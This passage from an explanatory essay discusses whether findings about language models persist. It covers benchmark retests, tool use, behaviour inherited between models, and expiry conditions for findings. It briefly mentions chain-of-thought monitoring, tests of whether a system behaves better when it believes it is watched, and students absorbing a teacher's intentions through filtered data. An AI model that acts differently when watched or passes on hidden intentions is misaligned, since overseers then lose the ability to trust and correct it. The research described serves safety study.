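The value in the first row is lowest if no two conditions ever fail together, because their chances of failing then add up to 0.6. It is highest if the other two conditions fail only when the least durable one does. Shared causes of failure make a finding more likely to survive if it needs every condition, but less likely if any one is enough, because the other conditions tend to fail at the same time.

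Safety plans can also depend on several conditions at once. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring models' written reasoning, but warn that its readability may depend on current training methods and architectures.

### Checking forecasts against later models

The 2024 retest by McCoy and colleagues supports their forecast about answer probability. On shift ciphers, accuracy on the least probable answers rose from 13% with GPT-4 to 47% with o1, while accuracy on the most probable answers rose from 51% to 92%, so the gap grew slightly, from 38 points to 45. Even if better estimation eventually closes the gap, the gap can widen before then if accuracy on the probable answers improves first.

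The pattern also appeared when o1 decoded Pig Latin, swapped articles with the words before them, and reversed lists. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

A finding can seem to have stopped holding because the test no longer reveals it. For example, o1 seemed no longer to be sensitive to how common a task is, since it did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks in the original tests. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded the common 13-place cipher better than a 12-place one, except when the answers were very probable. On acronyms, it scored 100% using first letters and 99.9% using second letters, but it used far more reasoning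 tokens for the second version.

Later tests used different tasks, and their results are mixed. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models with questions about increasingly complex sentences, some plausible and some implausible. With reasoning on, Claude's accuracy on easy questions about the most complex sentences rose by 48.9 points when the sentences were implausible and 13.7 points when they were plausible, so plausibility mattered less. Gemini and DeepSeek improved more on plausible sentences. All three had extra reasoning, so the effect must depend on something else that differs between them.

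GPT-5 was still strongly influenced by the usual meanings of symbols. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, Webb and Ramapuram (2026) found that it completed short arithmetic programs with 95% accuracy. When they gave the symbols new meanings, such as "9" for 6, and stated all the meanings in the prompt, GPT-5 used more tokens and mostly failed. Raising its token limit didn't solve the problem.

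The largest gap appeared in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 problems in various programming languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, the highest score was 11.2%, even with feedback from running the code. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public repositories as these languages, which suggests that the gap comes from the training text. But the obscure languages are also difficult by design, and scores didn't simply follow the amount of code available. The best score in Befunge-98, with 86 repositories, was higher than in Brainfuck, with 2,028.

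Within months, the same problems had become easy for one of the same models. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models as agents that could edit files, run code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across four of the obscure languages. For Brainfuck, it usually wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. It solved 79 of the 80 problems this way, but only 29 when it had to write Brainfuck directly.

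So the network was still much worse at writing the rare language, even though the complete system had almost no difficulty. McCoy and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that running Python code might get around probability sensitivity. A forecast should therefore specify whether it concerns the network alone or the network with tools, since tools can remove a failure without any change to pretraining.

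Some limits have lasted even though nobody knows their cause. Dai and Fan measured how many identical items 205 models could count before they usually got the total wrong. The median was 50 and the highest was 627, while Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Between the earliest and latest release years, the median rose by a factor of 1.6, while the amount of text that models could read at once grew about 80-fold. Reasoning didn't raise the median across 77 models tested with it on and off, though it typically used 224 times as many tokens. In six open-weight models, the early layers still held a signal of the count past the point where the models failed, but the signal didn't reach the answer. This record is a reason to expect slow progress without tools, but it doesn't show which change would remove the limit.

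When researchers don't agree on what caused a finding, they can also disagree about whether it still holds. In 2025, a team at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who attributes this to a training quirk in obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that newer models have only moved the limit further out, and unevenly. Testing current models on harder puzzles could help to decide between the two views. The original puzzles alone might now be too easy, as with o1's sorting test.

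### Behaviour that passes from one model to the next

The classifications describe a single training run, so they leave out how one model influences the next. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models will shape later ones by default. If so, a behaviour could persist after its original cause has gone.

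One route is the training text, since developers commonly train a model on successful answers and reasoning from an earlier one. Most of this text is included because it solves a problem, but it may carry more than the skill. Forethought cites experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In others, the student picked up a liking for some target despite a filter meant to detect it. Models may also learn from what people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT", though post-training removes most of the known effect of text about AI in general.

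Developers and users also resist change. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. To rewrite one, the developer has to get many teams to agree again, adapt the training pipeline and give up behaviour that has held up over billions of conversations. Companies that build software on a model come to rely on what it refuses to do, and users get attached to its manner, which made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o. Public expectations can also help preserve a behaviour. If people know that models don't favour their makers or a government, they would notice if that changed.

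Forethought expects narrow, noticeable behaviours to be the easiest to change, because developers can write training data to correct them, while broad attitudes may take longer. Software conventions and user habits also have little effect on new uses of AI, because nobody has formed expectations about them yet.

A habit may last even after its original cause is gone, because later models can learn it from text written by earlier ones. Suppose a habit has a 0.5 chance of lasting because its original cause persists and, independently, a 0.4 chance of lasting because later models learn it from earlier ones. Its chance of lasting is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.70. For the same reason, finding a habit in successive models is weaker evidence that a shared objective causes it than it seems.

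### If advanced AI works differently

The most capable future systems might not be language models. Even then, some current research should remain useful, because a method can be reused where its original results don't hold. For example, OpenAI's researchers reused the two-choice scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining* on a different model, although the original result only partly carried over.

Tests that use only a system's inputs and outputs depend least on how it works. Researchers could give another kind of AI the same dangerous tasks, or check whether it behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. They could also repeat many training experiments, such as teaching a system to misbehave in one narrow setting and checking whether the misbehaviour spreads. Methods for breaking a network's activity into small, separately interpretable parts might transfer too, since any general system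 needs only some of its knowledge for a given task. Translating another system's internal states into those of a language model is less certain to work, because it depends on the two having similar representations, and the evidence on convergence is mixed.

Language models may also help to build, test and monitor the systems that replace them. If so, making language models honest and reliable would reduce the risk from their successors, even if no finding about language models applied directly to those successors.

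There are good objections to assuming that findings about language models will transfer to other systems. Research on written reasoning would be of little use for a system that doesn't write down its reasoning. A test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that generalises differently, and rerunning the test would reveal this only if researchers also compared the results with the new system's behaviour elsewhere. Better-behaved language models could also speed up the development of dangerous successors. The case for transfer is therefore strongest for questions, experimental designs and tests that researchers can check again, and weakest for particular numerical results.

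### Attaching an expiry condition

An expiry condition states which change should end a finding and how anyone could tell. It takes six steps to write one:

1. Describe the finding narrowly, including the models, the task and whether the models had tools.
2. List the conditions it depends on, and note whether it needs all of them or whether any one is enough. Mark those that no experiment has varied.
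3. For each condition, name a change that outsiders could observe, such as a published training method.
4. Choose a date and estimate each condition's chance of lasting until then. Combine the chances, and give a range if one decision could affect several conditions.
5. Check whether later models could inherit the behaviour from earlier ones.
6. Decide in advance on a retest that is hard enough to leave room for errors, and on the result that would count as the end of the finding.

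For the reversal curse, the condition might read: "Without tools, and when the fact is not in the prompt, language models usually fail to recall a fact in reverse if their training text gave it in only one order. This should end in models whose training makes them predict the first entity from the second. Researchers should test each new training method on invented facts. The finding no longer holds for a method if accuracy in the two directions differs by less than five percentage points."
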